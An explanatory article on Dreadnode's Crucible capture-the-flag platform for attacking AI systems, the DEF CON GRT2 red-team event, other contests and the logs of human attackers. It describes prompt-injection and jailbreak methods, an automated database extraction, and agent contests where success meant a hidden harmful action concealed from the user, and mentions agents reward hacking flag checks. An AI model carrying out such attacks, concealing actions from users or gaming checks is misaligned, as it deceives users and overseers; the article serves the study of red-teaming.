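# Dreadnode Crucible: a capture-the-flag platform for AI security

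## What is Crucible, and how does a challenge work?

Crucible is an online platform, built by the security company Dreadnode, where people practice attacking artificial intelligence systems. In each challenge, the player must make one AI system fail in a particular way, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret or causing an image classifier to mistake one object for another. A player who succeeds receives a string of characters, called the flag, and submits it for credit.

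Crucible combines AI red teaming with the capture-the-flag contest (CTF), a format that people in computer security have long used for training. Red teaming an AI system means testing it by trying to make it fail or misbehave. In a CTF, the organizers hide a secret string behind each problem, and players prove they have solved the problem by presenting the string.

### Origins

Dreadnode's founders are Will Pearce, who previously led NVIDIA's AI red team, and Nick Landers, who was vice president of research at the security firm NetSPI, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*. In *Dreadnode*, an interview published by Decibel, one of their investors, the founders describe their 2019 project, Proof Pudding. They worked out the scoring model inside Proofpoint's commercial email filter and could then write phishing emails that got past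 it. They call Crucible their first platform, meant to teach security researchers how to "Hack AI".

Crucible's format came from contests at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference. In 2022, the AI Village, a community of data scientists and hackers that runs events there, held a month-long machine-learning CTF with NVIDIA's red team. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* reports that more than 3,000 people from over 70 countries worked on its 22 challenges. The next year's contest included challenges named Cluster and Granny, which Rob Mulla works through in his video *AI CTF Solutions*. Dreadnode later listed a Cluster series and a Granny series on Crucible, so at least some of the platform's challenges seem to have come from the DEF CON contests.

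The servers of the 2022 contest have since gone offline, but Crucible stayed up and kept records. It was running by 16 February 2024, the first day in the logs that Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analyzed for Dreadnode in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). The company created a public repository of resources for players on 29 March, according to Ecosyste.ms' *crucible-resources*. Live events also used the platform, including Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32 and a Singapore government contest.

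### From the task description to the flag

In the challenge "whatistheflag", for example, the player has to get a language model to reveal a secret string by chatting with it. The string is in the model's system prompt (the operator's instructions, which users normally cannot see), and the model has been told to keep it secret.

The player first reads a short description of the goal and opens a starter notebook, a document that combines explanation with ready-to-run Python code. Dreadnode's *Challenge Notebook Architecture* explains a notebook cell by cell, using a dummy challenge. The first cell stores the player's personal access key and the challenge's address. The next installs the software libraries the challenge needs. A short function then sends the player's text to the challenge and returns the reply. Players who prefer not to code can type into a chat page in the browser instead.

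Either way, the message goes to a small web application that is isolated from the other challenges. The application passes the message to the model and returns the output. Players never see the code or the model's internals. According to Mulla and colleagues, Crucible logs the time, input and output of every exchange, and whether it succeeded.

The model will usually refuse a direct request for the secret. Players tend to succeed by giving it a task that does not look like disclosure but that it can only do properly by repeating part of its instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model disregard its operator's instructions. It is possible because the model processes the operator's instructions and the user's message as one run of text, and nothing strictly enforces the priority of the operator's instructions.

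After obtaining the flag, the player pastes it into the last cell of the notebook and submits it, and the server reports whether it is correct. Crucible's flags are cryptographically signed tokens, so the server can distinguish flags it issued from invented ones. This matters more than in an ordinary CTF because a language model will readily make up a string that looks like a flag when players press it for one.

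Players can also use their own tools through the programming interface. Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source framework for automating red teaming released in February 2024, includes a ready-made connection to Crucible. In *Pitting AI Against AI*, Fehrman used PyRIT on the beginners' challenge "Bear 4", in which a model hides the name of a bear. Fehrman gave a second model, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o mini, the goal and general instructions to persuade the target, and let it send up to 20 messages. PyRIT checked each reply for a flag and passed it back to the attacking model, which adjusted its next message. The attacking model simply kept asking for a different name, and its seventh message produced a flag. The experiment cost about 25 cents.

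### The families of challenge

Only some of Crucible's challenges involve language models. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, June 2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on Crucible, sorts 70 of the challenges as follows.

| Category | Challenges | What the player tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20 | Make a language model disregard its operator's instructions |
| Data analysis | 14 | Find a flag hidden in data |
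| Evasion | 12 | Alter an input so that a model misclassifies it |
| Model inversion | 5 | Reconstruct training data from a model's outputs |
| System exploitation | 5 | Get through the model to the system behind it |
| Prompt injection with retrieval | 5 | Subvert a model that looks up documents before it answers |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | Extract the operator's hidden instructions |
| Fingerprinting | 2 | Work out which model is answering |
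| Model data tampering | 2 | Interfere with a model's data |
| Model extraction | 1 | Build a working copy of a model by querying it |
| Data poisoning | 1 | Exploit corrupted training data |

Evasion is the classic attack on machine learning. A classifier turns an input into a score, and the player makes small changes to the input until the score crosses a threshold. In the Granny series, the input is a picture. The 2023 versions got progressively harder. One applied JPEG compression to the altered picture, which can erase small changes, and another was a single-pixel attack. Evasion also works on other kinds of data, including sound, where a player distorts a recording so that a speech recognizer transcribes it incorrectly. Dreadnode offers "What is My IP?" as its starting example of evasion.

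In an extraction challenge such as "Extractor", the player sends many queries to a model and uses the answers to build another that behaves the same way. Proof Pudding was a real case of extraction followed by evasion. The founders worked out how the filter scored emails, which let them find ones that would pass. Dreadnode's documentation also classes pulling data out of hidden prompts as extraction, while the benchmark counts system prompt leakage separately, so the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of convention.

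Inversion means working backwards from a model's outputs to its inputs. Dreadnode's example on Crucible is "Genigma". In an easier example to picture, from the 2022 DEF CON contest, competitors could only query an image classifier and had to recover training images whose characters spelled out the flag. Some changed pixels at random and watched the scores. Others guessed that the training set included EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters, and submitted those images to the classifier. NVIDIA describes the task as membership inference, which means determining whether a given example was in the training data, but at least one competitor solved it by inversion.

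Fingerprinting identifies a model, or the source of its training, from habits such as its phrasing or characteristic mistakes. Data analysis may not involve an attack. In "Arrayz1", for example, the player has to find the flag in the data.

System exploitation is closest to conventional hacking. In these challenges, the language model connects to another system, perhaps a database or a command shell, and turns users' requests into queries or commands. A player who controls what the model writes can control what the other system runs. Dreadnode gives "Librarian" as its example. Many challenges also require a chain of attacks, in which identifying the model, for instance, is only the first step.

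Dreadnode rates analysis challenges as the easiest on average, evasion and exploitation as intermediate, and extraction and inversion as the hardest. It suggests newcomers start with the four Bear challenges, then move on to the Puppeteer and "What is the Flag?" series.

Counts of Crucible's challenges vary by date and source. There were 72 in June 2025, including two that Dawson and colleagues left out of their benchmark, one because its target produced enormous amounts of text and one because it needed physical hardware. Bugcrowd's *Leveraging agents, crafting exploits, and mining the hidden gems of AI security* gives "80+", while the directory CyberSecTools still listed "65+" in June 2026. The benchmark's figure is the best of these because it comes with a date and a breakdown.

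### What a flag proves

A server can verify thousands of submitted flags in the same way, without an expert reading each conversation to decide whether the model misbehaved. This is why Crucible could later be used for large studies of human and machine attackers.

A captured flag shows only that, on one occasion, one input got the required result from one configuration of one system. Language models answer with some randomness, so the same message may fail on the next try, as Fehrman warns readers who repeat the Bear 4 attack. Failing to capture the flag doesn't show that a target is safe, because the next player may succeed. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programs, similarly calls red teaming of language models a snapshot of a system under specific adversarial conditions.

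The Bear 4 run also shows that a flag can come without much of a breach. None of the target's replies confirmed that it held a secret. It kept suggesting famous bears until one suggestion came back with a flag. A model with no secret could have produced the same name by going through well-known cartoons, so the flag proves that the right name appeared in the output but not that the target leaked it.

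Crucible's language models came from OpenAI and from two hosting companies, Groq and TogetherAI. Many targets ran older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, so success against them is weak evidence about current systems. Most challenges kept the same model throughout the period that Mulla and colleagues studied, but Dreadnode changed the model in others when a provider retired it or a better one appeared. Mulla and colleagues regard these swaps as a chance to see how vulnerabilities change from model to model. In May 2025, Dreadnode also made some challenges more difficult to keep pace with improving models (Dreadnode, 2025). Two people who solved the same challenge months apart may therefore have faced different models or levels of difficulty.

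Finally, a flag doesn't show who or what solved the challenge. This has become a serious problem in traditional CTFs. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* says that organizers can spend months on a new challenge, and then a model released the day before the contest solves it on the first attempt. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) says that by December 2025 AI could apparently solve the cryptography problems at hxp, one of the harder contests, without human help.

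In May 2026, Dreadnode added a second check to its newer evaluation system. Once an agent's flag has been accepted, a language model reviews what the agent did. Dreadnode's *Release Notes* (2026) describe this as a defense against reward hacking, where an agent passes a check without doing the task as intended.

### Crucible in late 2026

It is unclear whether Crucible still accepts players. In April 2025, Dreadnode listed it with two newer products, Strikes and Spyglass, on the front page of its documentation and released a new challenge, "Voyager". The last mention of Crucible in Dreadnode's 2025 release notes is a 21 November fix for a bug that could cause endless redirects when users tried to open it.

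The notes from May to 22 October 2026 contain no mention of Crucible, not even an announcement that it has closed. The May 2026 index of Dreadnode's documentation has no section for it. The June 2026 directory entry is only weak evidence that Crucible is still offered, because directories often keep listings long after a service has gone. Dreadnode has most likely dropped Crucible as a product, though some challenges may still run.

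Dreadnode now describes its product as a terminal-based platform for building, evaluating and deploying offensive security agents. Its *AI Red Teaming* product includes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses among more than 100 attack strategies and scores the results. Dreadnode's *Tasks* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and rules for verifying success, which were also parts of a Crucible challenge. The instruction is now addressed to an agent, and Dreadnode does not call tasks a replacement for Crucible. In September 2026, the company made three targets available to all its customers for practising extraction, evasion, inversion and membership inference: a fraud detector, a handwritten-digit classifier and a film-review classifier.

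## How was Crucible used at DEF CON 32, and how does it compare with other public contests?

The AI Village ran Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2) on Crucible at DEF CON 32 in Las Vegas in August 2024. Participants questioned a language model and looked for behavior that contradicted its model card, a document stating what a model is for, how it performs and where it falls short. Anyone who found a contradiction wrote a flaw report, using data to argue that the model systematically departed from its card. GRT2 was not a capture-the-flag contest, since there was no hidden string to find.

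When AI Village announced GRT2, it described the first Generative Red Team (GRT1), held a year earlier, as a CTF in which people found single examples of a model behaving poorly. Developers can dismiss a single example because nobody expects a language model to behave well every time. GRT2 required more than the one success that earns a flag. Participants had to estimate how often the model failed on a representative set of prompts, and a flaw report needed both that failure rate and something to compare it with.

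The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. WildGuard, another of the institute's models, screened for harmful requests and responses. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety organization, served as the "vendor panel" and judged each report on its significance, its evidence and whether it contradicted the card. They had deliberately made the card easy to attack by presenting OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, with WildGuard blocking the harmful ones.

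Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the payout at $7,850, to 48 people, which would be about one in ten participants. Neither source breaks down its total, so the $450 difference is unexplained.

### How a report reached the judges

The organizers had three months to go from idea to event, so they adapted existing software. The data format came from Inspect, a framework for writing model evaluations that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had published. It gave the panel each report's inputs, results and settings in the same format. Crucible passed participants' prompts to OLMo and saved the answers. It also had a form where participants selected their prompts and explained which part of the model card the answers contradicted. Crucible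 then sent the finished report to Bugcrowd, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for finding security bugs. The judges used Bugcrowd to request changes, accept or reject reports, and pay bounties.

Together these systems logged every prompt and every answer. A participant who ran a prompt 50 times and reported only the five failures could not mislead anyone, because the judges could look up the other 45 answers.

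Participants were meant to warm up on Dreadnode's web page for Crucible and then submit data through the programming interface, but most stayed on the web page. McGregor and colleagues say that most of the accepted reports also came from the web page, because it took much less work and because the panel and participants negotiated ways to gather enough evidence there. However, the organizers wrote in a notice after the first day that the page was good for a proof of concept but that changing the model card required the programming interface. Both accounts can be true if many of the accepted reports were small.

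### Why the rules changed after the first day

Hackers are used to needing only one successful attack to prove that a system is vulnerable. On the first day, many submitted single prompts that had bypassed the guardrails. Most were jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that, after half a day of judging, the panel had raised payments tenfold, to $500, for reports that showed a need to change the model card. The panel also introduced a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt that produced a violation. The judges reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier, though a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it exposed a general failure.

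The organizers' main reason was statistical. If a system behaves properly 99 percent of the time, a person needs 100 attempts on average to see it fail, and that failure adds nothing to what the 99 percent figure already implied. They also wanted newcomers to have an achievable goal, so they offered the small bounty. McGregor and colleagues later judged that the lower tier had kept people participating but had "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce and submit for $50 each. They recommend that other developers still reward single examples, but with limits.

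### The two winners

Dustin Farley, the security engineer in McGregor and colleagues' account, earned $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he writes that it was his first DEF CON and that he was relatively new to language models. He filed several reports from his phone because the event's laptop logged him out after an hour. The judges told him to quote the model card line he was disputing and compare the card's failure rate with the one he observed, and he then went to their table to ask what a model card was.

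That night he ran 20 different prompts 25 times each and filed a report at 3 a.m. The judges wanted still more data. On Saturday, staff from the UK institute taught him to use the notebook, and after revising again he got his first $500.

He had found that scattering stray characters through a harmful request made OLMo less likely to refuse it. The panel added to the model card that such noise could lower the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent, which means the model could fail to refuse about three times as many. His other large bounty was for malicious-code requests that described the code as harmless. Seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work brought his total to $2,350.

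Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report and describes the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET. On the first day, Shea-Blymyer earned a bounty for a jailbreak that switched between languages and output formats. Shea-Blymyer found the new rules confusing until learning, from a talk with an organizer, that the target was the model card.

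The card made broad claims about OLMo's abilities and did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law, which worked but meant reading every answer closely. Answers about laws that did not exist were much easier to score, because any summary of a made-up bill had to be false and no lawyer was needed to check it. The judges liked the first eight prompts and asked for 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The panel then added a warning to the card that the model might give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

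The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation, but participants did not see it, so the event itself partly created the gap in the card. But the report also measured how readily OLMo invented legal documents, and lawyers had by then filed court papers containing cases invented by other chatbots. The judges ranked the finding above any jailbreak because it concerned a whole class of uses.

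It was also the kind of finding the organizers had recommended. *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, which AI Village posted before the event, listed six strategies from easy to hard, starting with picking a hazardous use and measuring its safety. Most participants instead targeted the filter, although systematically bypassing it was fifth on the list.

### What the organizers learned

While reading reports, the panel found that it had connected WildGuard to OLMo more loosely than intended. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the software sent the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made the system easier to jailbreak, and participants did not know about it. Many reports therefore partly reflected how the two models were connected. Farley's percentages describe the system at the event and may not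 hold for OLMo or WildGuard in another product. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a developer's documentation should describe the performance of the complete system.

Judging took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review, and CSET (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop all weekend. The judges did the easiest checks first and returned most reports at that stage, usually because the report gave an example of a known weakness without evidence of a systematic one. Spot checks also turned up several reports whose data did not support their arguments. Farley ran out of time to add the statistics to his last report.

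Some judgments needed expertise outside computing, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. What counts as harmful also varies between countries and can depend on why the user is asking. The panel had legal experts available and suspects that it coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. A more varied public would send a developer more varied reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organization that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

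The tool they most wanted was one that let participants label each answer themselves, for example as safe or unsafe. Without it, participants had to describe their labels in free text, and the automatic scores caused more confusion than they resolved. They also wanted report templates, public examples of successful reports, and a reputation system to filter out careless submitters. Farley's list of requests also begins with an example report.

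### Did the data appear?

The AI Village had promised to publish everything immediately after the event, including every report, every appeal, everything the model saw and every response. At least part of this appeared. Dreadnode lists a public dataset called "grt2" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It has about 121,000 rows and was last updated on 20 September 2024, six weeks after the event. Its size suggests a log of prompts and answers, but the listing doesn't show whether the reports and appeals are included. The panel separately published its standard replies to participants, the original model card and the changes to that card.

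### Other public contests

GRT1, held at DEF CON 31 in August 2023, was much larger and required much less of each participant. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers, on a platform built by Scale AI. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic error or claim that an imaginary ocean was real. A panel awarded points for accepted outputs. The organizers planned to release all the data publicly in August 2024, but OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes the released dataset as "semi-public".

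For GRT3, at DEF CON 33 in August 2025, the AI Village moved further from the capture-the-flag format. In *Generative Red Team 3*, it invited people to look for errors in evaluations. An evaluation consists of test inputs and code that checks the model's outputs, and developers rely on evaluations for the figures on a model card. The village also conceded that GRT1 and GRT2 had produced findings in formats that developers found hard to use at scale. It still announced a capture-the-flag contest for DEF CON 34, HalCTF, in which AI agents capture the flags.

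The Singapore AI CTF was a conventional Crucible-style contest run by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, with Dreadnode as its vendor. According to GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (26 Oct 2024)* (2024), teams of up to four collected flags in seven categories, including prompt injection, model inversion and data analysis. A 48-hour online round began on 26 October, and a four-hour final followed on 5 November. The top prize was 10,000 Singapore dollars. GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (11 Oct 2025)* (2025) reports attendance of over 1,600 at the first contest and advertises challenges "developed in-house" for the second.

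Two academic contests closely resemble Crucible's language-model challenges. HackAPrompt was a worldwide prompt-hacking competition whose organizers published a paper on it in 2023. Mulla and colleagues credit such contests with introducing several common attack techniques. The other contest, at the IEEE SaTML conference in 2024, involved a secret string in a system prompt, as in "whatistheflag", but teams built their own defenses before attacking one another's systems. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* reports that attackers got past every defense at least once.

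The largest contests now come from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Contestants attack agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. AI systems decided first whether an attempt had succeeded, and human experts handled appeals.

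*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a later, three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

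| Contest | Target | Test of success | Judge | Reward | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRT1, 2023 | Models from eight developers | A bad output of a given kind | Human panel | Points, and a graphics card for each of the top three | Semi-public dataset |
| GRT2, 2024 | OLMo with WildGuard | Evidence that the model card is wrong | Vendor panel | $50 or $500 a report, plus grand prizes | Dataset of 121,000 rows |
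| Singapore AI CTF, 2024 | Challenges in seven categories | A flag | Automatic check | Up to SGD 10,000 a team | None announced |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | 22 models acting as agents | A breach of the agent's rules | AI, with human experts on appeal | $171,800 pool | Benchmark with a private leaderboard |
| Gray Swan, three-week contest | 13 models acting as agents | A harmful action, usually concealed | A program and a language model | $40,000 pool | 95 attacks; the rest only to developers and government institutes |

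The percentages from Gray Swan's contests mean something different from the failure rates in a GRT2 report, though they look similar. They are calculated from whatever attempts participants happened to make, and participants could choose their targets and reuse tricks that had worked. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the figures as measures of security in real use. For a fairer comparison between models, they reran 2,679 successful attacks against the 13 models and two more.

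Gray Swan now runs this contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists five more rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August, and describes a three-week public bounty on agents in commercial use.

### Was Crucible at Black Hat?

Dreadnode probably ran some sort of contest on Crucible at Black Hat 2024, a commercial security conference held just before DEF CON, but the evidence is one clause from the company itself. Mulla and colleagues name the conference among the official competition events that adopted Crucible, without giving details. Dreadnode was certainly there, because NVIDIA (2024) describes a two-day course that the two companies taught at the conference, with practical exercises in evasion, inversion, poisoning and prompt injection. NVIDIA does not mention Crucible or a contest. Decibel has a picture captioned as Dreadnode's first "Man vs. Machine"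 challenge at Black Hat, but gives no year.

### Are crowds worth the trouble?

One argument for testing language models with crowds is that the models can do so many things. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, argues in the *Almanack* that even the largest companies can't afford test data for every use, and that a small team will always miss something. AI Village says a large crowd working creatively can find more problems than a few experts. Crowds can also make far more attempts than any in-house team could, such as the 1.8 million made in Gray Swan's contest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, writing for NIST, calls competitions a "unique way" to assess how systems hold up against attackers.

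But a public contest may not attract a varied group of participants. GRT1's organizers sought variety by bringing in 220 community college students and others from 18 states. GRT2 drew mainly people already at a hacker conference, and most of them attacked the same filter. Mulla and colleagues warn that Crucible's users may not represent security researchers worldwide, partly because events and outreach attracted people from particular countries.

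Large totals can also be misleading because the important work may come from only a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant. Duplicates can also inflate these totals. The researchers could delete exact copies automatically, but they left in repeated uses of one strategy because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

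Judging limits how large a contest can be. Gray Swan can handle hundreds of thousands of attempts, and Crucible can check any number of flags, because the organizers define success beforehand. Contestants therefore can't win by finding a problem nobody had thought of. GRT2 allowed for such problems, but it needed a room of experts to judge 200 reports. Its best find came from someone with a background in both policy research and neural network testing, which is a better argument for inviting different kinds of people than for inviting more people.

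## What do Crucible's logs show about human attackers?

In April 2025, Dreadnode published an analysis of the messages people had sent to Crucible's language models. Mulla and colleagues examined 214,271 attempts (single messages to a challenge) by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over the 400 days ending on 21 March 2025. Their main finding was that people who used programs to send their attacks solved more challenges than people who typed everything by hand.

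### Two percent of attempts, half of the challenges

About 1.97 percent of the attempts succeeded, but users solved 48.8 percent of the challenges they took on. The second figure treats all of one user's attempts at one challenge as a single user-challenge pair. Someone who fails 40 times and then gets the flag has a success rate of about 2 percent by attempts and 100 percent by pairs.

There were 6,627 pairs, with an average of about 32 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 1.97 percent chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success about 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9803³²). That is very close to the real figure, but partly by luck, because attempts were spread unevenly. The challenge brig1, where players must get a tool-using model to run system commands, drew 55,201 attempts, a quarter of the total, and only 14 of the 311 people who tried it succeeded.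 Without brig1, the success rate per attempt would be about 2.6 percent. On the easiest challenge, pieceofcake, more than one attempt in four succeeded.

The 1.97 percent also includes repeat successes, since there were 4,214 successful attempts but only 3,233 solved pairs. Some messages were probably not meant to succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper on a contest in hiding instructions in emails, notes that participants may submit harmless prompts just to see how the defenses react.

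Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had a similar gap. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 12.7 percent per user session. Success rates from different contests are therefore comparable only if they measure the same thing.

### How Mulla and colleagues identified automation

Crucible did not ask players whether they were using a script, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They first split the logs into sessions, each a run of messages from one user to one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They dropped sessions shorter than one second as technical artifacts, which left 19,823 sessions.

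They then labeled the sessions in three stages. First, they used simple rules for the clearest cases. A session was automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any 60 seconds, and manual if it had 10 or fewer. These rules labeled 7,603 sessions, and the researchers labeled another 159 by hand. Next, they trained a classifier on features such as the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses. Finally, they sent the sessions that the classifier flagged as likely automated to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which read the actual messages.

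Mulla and colleagues' final count was 868 automated sessions and 18,944 manual ones. They classed a user's attempt at a challenge as automated if any of its sessions was automated, even if the user had typed the winning message by hand.

"The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming" acknowledges that its rules probably labeled some manual sessions as automated, especially where people typed at a regular pace. The rules can also miss automated attacks. Fehrman's automated attack on Bear 4 would have counted as manual because it needed only seven messages. "Automated" here mostly means that someone sent many messages in a machine-like pattern, not that an AI system devised the attack.

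### What they found

| Approach | Pairs | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual sessions | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (both rows above) | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| Manual sessions only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |

The difference of almost 22 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The automated solve rate was also higher on 25 of the 30 individual challenges. But 17 of the challenges had fewer than ten automated pairs, so the results for single challenges are unreliable. The 75 percent automated solve rate on "turtle", for instance, probably represents three people out of four.

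Mulla and colleagues give one example each of an automated and a manual attack. The automated attack targeted popcorn, a chatbot connected to a film database with a hidden table. The program sent 614 messages, varying the database syntax, the names and the surrounding language. The last message slightly misspelled a name and presented the request as harmless. The model refused the request but printed the protected contents in the same reply. In the manual attack, a player solved "whatistheflag" in 12 messages by making the disclosure part of a word game.

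The researchers argue that a person would probably have given up on popcorn after dozens of failures. That is plausible, but both of their examples are hand-picked successes. About half of the people who used automation on popcorn never solved it.

### Does automation explain the difference?

People who wrote scripts might simply have chosen easier challenges. This can be checked with the study's table, which lists the number of users for each challenge, the share who used automation and the solve rate of those who did not. Multiplying the first two gives the approximate number of automated user-challenge pairs. Multiplying that by the manual solve rate gives the number of solves to expect if automated users had done no better than manual users on the same challenges.

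| Challenge | Automated pairs | Manual solve rate | Expected solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 39 | 84% | 33 |
| puppeteer3 | 34 | 52% | 17 |
| puppeteer4 | 27 | 60% | 16 |
| popcorn | 22 | 0% | 0 |
| whatistheflag | 20 | 71% | 14 |
| The other 25 | 203 | varies | 84 |
| **All 30** | **345** | **47.8%** | **165** |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in the totals.)

The expected solve rate is about 48 percent, almost the same as the overall manual rate. The actual automated rate was 69.5 percent, so the mix of challenges does not explain the gap between the manual and automated rates.

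Two challenges, popcorn and deeptweak, slightly distort the comparison. Nobody solved either manually, but only about four people tried popcorn by hand and 17 tried deeptweak. Without these two challenges, the success rate is roughly 54 percent for manual attempts and 71.5 percent for automated ones, which is still a large gap.

This does not show that automation caused the extra solves. A person who can write an attack script probably knows more about programming and language models than the average visitor, and might have done better by hand too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language-model defenses, warns about this kind of comparison because people in open contests range from experts to beginners, and judging by the average person can make human attackers look weaker than they are.

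Persistence is an even bigger problem because the labels depend on it. Players could be labeled automated only if they sent more than ten messages in a session, and the number of requests was also the classifier's most important feature. A player who gave up after five messages therefore counts as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues say the consistent difference in performance helps validate their labels, but labels that only identified persistent people would produce the same difference.

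Another bias, in the opposite direction, would make automation look less useful than it is. The researchers point out that people who solve a challenge in a few minutes have no reason to write a script, so automation is more common among those who got stuck. This may be why mixed pairs did worse than purely automated ones.

A better test would compare users who made similar numbers of attempts on the same challenge, or the same users with and without scripts. The logs should allow both comparisons, but the study reports neither.

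Mulla and colleagues recommend that defenders limit the rate of requests and watch for systematic probing. These measures would hinder a persistent person as well as a script, but would do little against the many players who needed only a few messages.

### Figures that do not add up

Several of the study's other numbers are wrong or inconsistent.

- **The share of users who automated.** Mulla and colleagues say that 5.2 percent of users employed automation, and elsewhere that 5.2 percent of attacks did. The figure is actually 347 of 6,627 pairs. Since one user could try up to 30 challenges, those pairs could belong to anywhere from 12 to 347 people. The researchers also give a range of 3 to 5 percent of users, which may be right.
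- **The size of automated sessions.** They report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session. With 868 such sessions, that makes about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset. If their average of 8.0 attempts per manual session is correct, only about 63,000 attempts remain for the automated ones, or roughly 72 each.
- **The judges' votes.** The researchers describe a "majority-rule approach" in which a session counted as automated if any judge said so. GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, so that rule can't give 868. Requiring both judges to agree can't either, because Claude flagged only 580.
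- **The speed of manual solves.** They say that successful manual efforts were 5.2 times faster, but the medians they give, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of 7.7. They also give a median of 22 minutes for all users who solved challenges. A combined median has to lie between those of the two groups, so this must be some other measure.

Mulla and colleagues' explanation of which tasks suit automation also has problems. They conclude that scripts were more successful and faster on challenges that call for systematic exploration, but their example is "whatistheflag4", which people solved 6.7 times faster by hand. Their example of the opposite pattern is "popcorn". They give a manual solve time of 167 minutes for it, but their table lists no manual solves for it.

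The reported solve rates are consistent with the table of challenges, where users total 6,627 and solves total 3,233. This gives the reported overall rate of 48.79 percent, and the rates for the automated and manual groups also fit these totals. The logs therefore show that persistent players often won despite a low success rate per message, that automation was uncommon, and that those who used it solved more of the same challenges. The claims about speed and about which kinds of challenge favor scripts are much weaker.

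### What "time to solve" measures

Mulla and colleagues measured the time from a user's first message on a challenge to the successful one, including breaks. A player who tried a challenge, forgot about it and solved it a week later would be recorded as taking 168 hours, even if the work lasted ten minutes. The researchers chose this measure because people may think about a problem while away from the keyboard, but it can't distinguish that thinking from sleep or loss of interest.

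A few long gaps greatly inflate the average solve times. On "whatistheflag4", the median manual solve took 3.9 minutes, but the average was 321 hours. The median is much closer to the effort most successful players made.

Even the medians are a poor way to compare manual and automated attacks. When a player used both, timing started with the first message, so the automated time can include an earlier manual phase and the hours spent writing the script. If the player wrote the script before sending any messages, that work isn't counted. Some of the fastest manual solves may also have been copied from a teammate or a published walkthrough.

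The only automated solve of brig1 took 7,512.7 hours, or 313 days. But the study's record of the models behind each challenge lists brig1 only from 24 September 2024, 178 days before the data ends. The automated solve times for brig2 and librarian are also longer than their listed periods. The most likely explanation is that the challenges were running before the record starts, in which case it is unclear which models the early players faced.

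Dreadnode used times similar to these as the human baseline in its later benchmark of AI agents. Dawson and colleagues published two months after the first study but list fewer people for the same challenges, with 180 instead of 492 for bear4 and 90 instead of 311 for brig1. The reason is unclear. For pieceofcake, the average human time is 12.5 hours in the first study, with 92 users, and half an hour in the second, with 10. Because the average can change this much with the choice of users, it is not a reliable measure of human ability.

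### Who the attackers were

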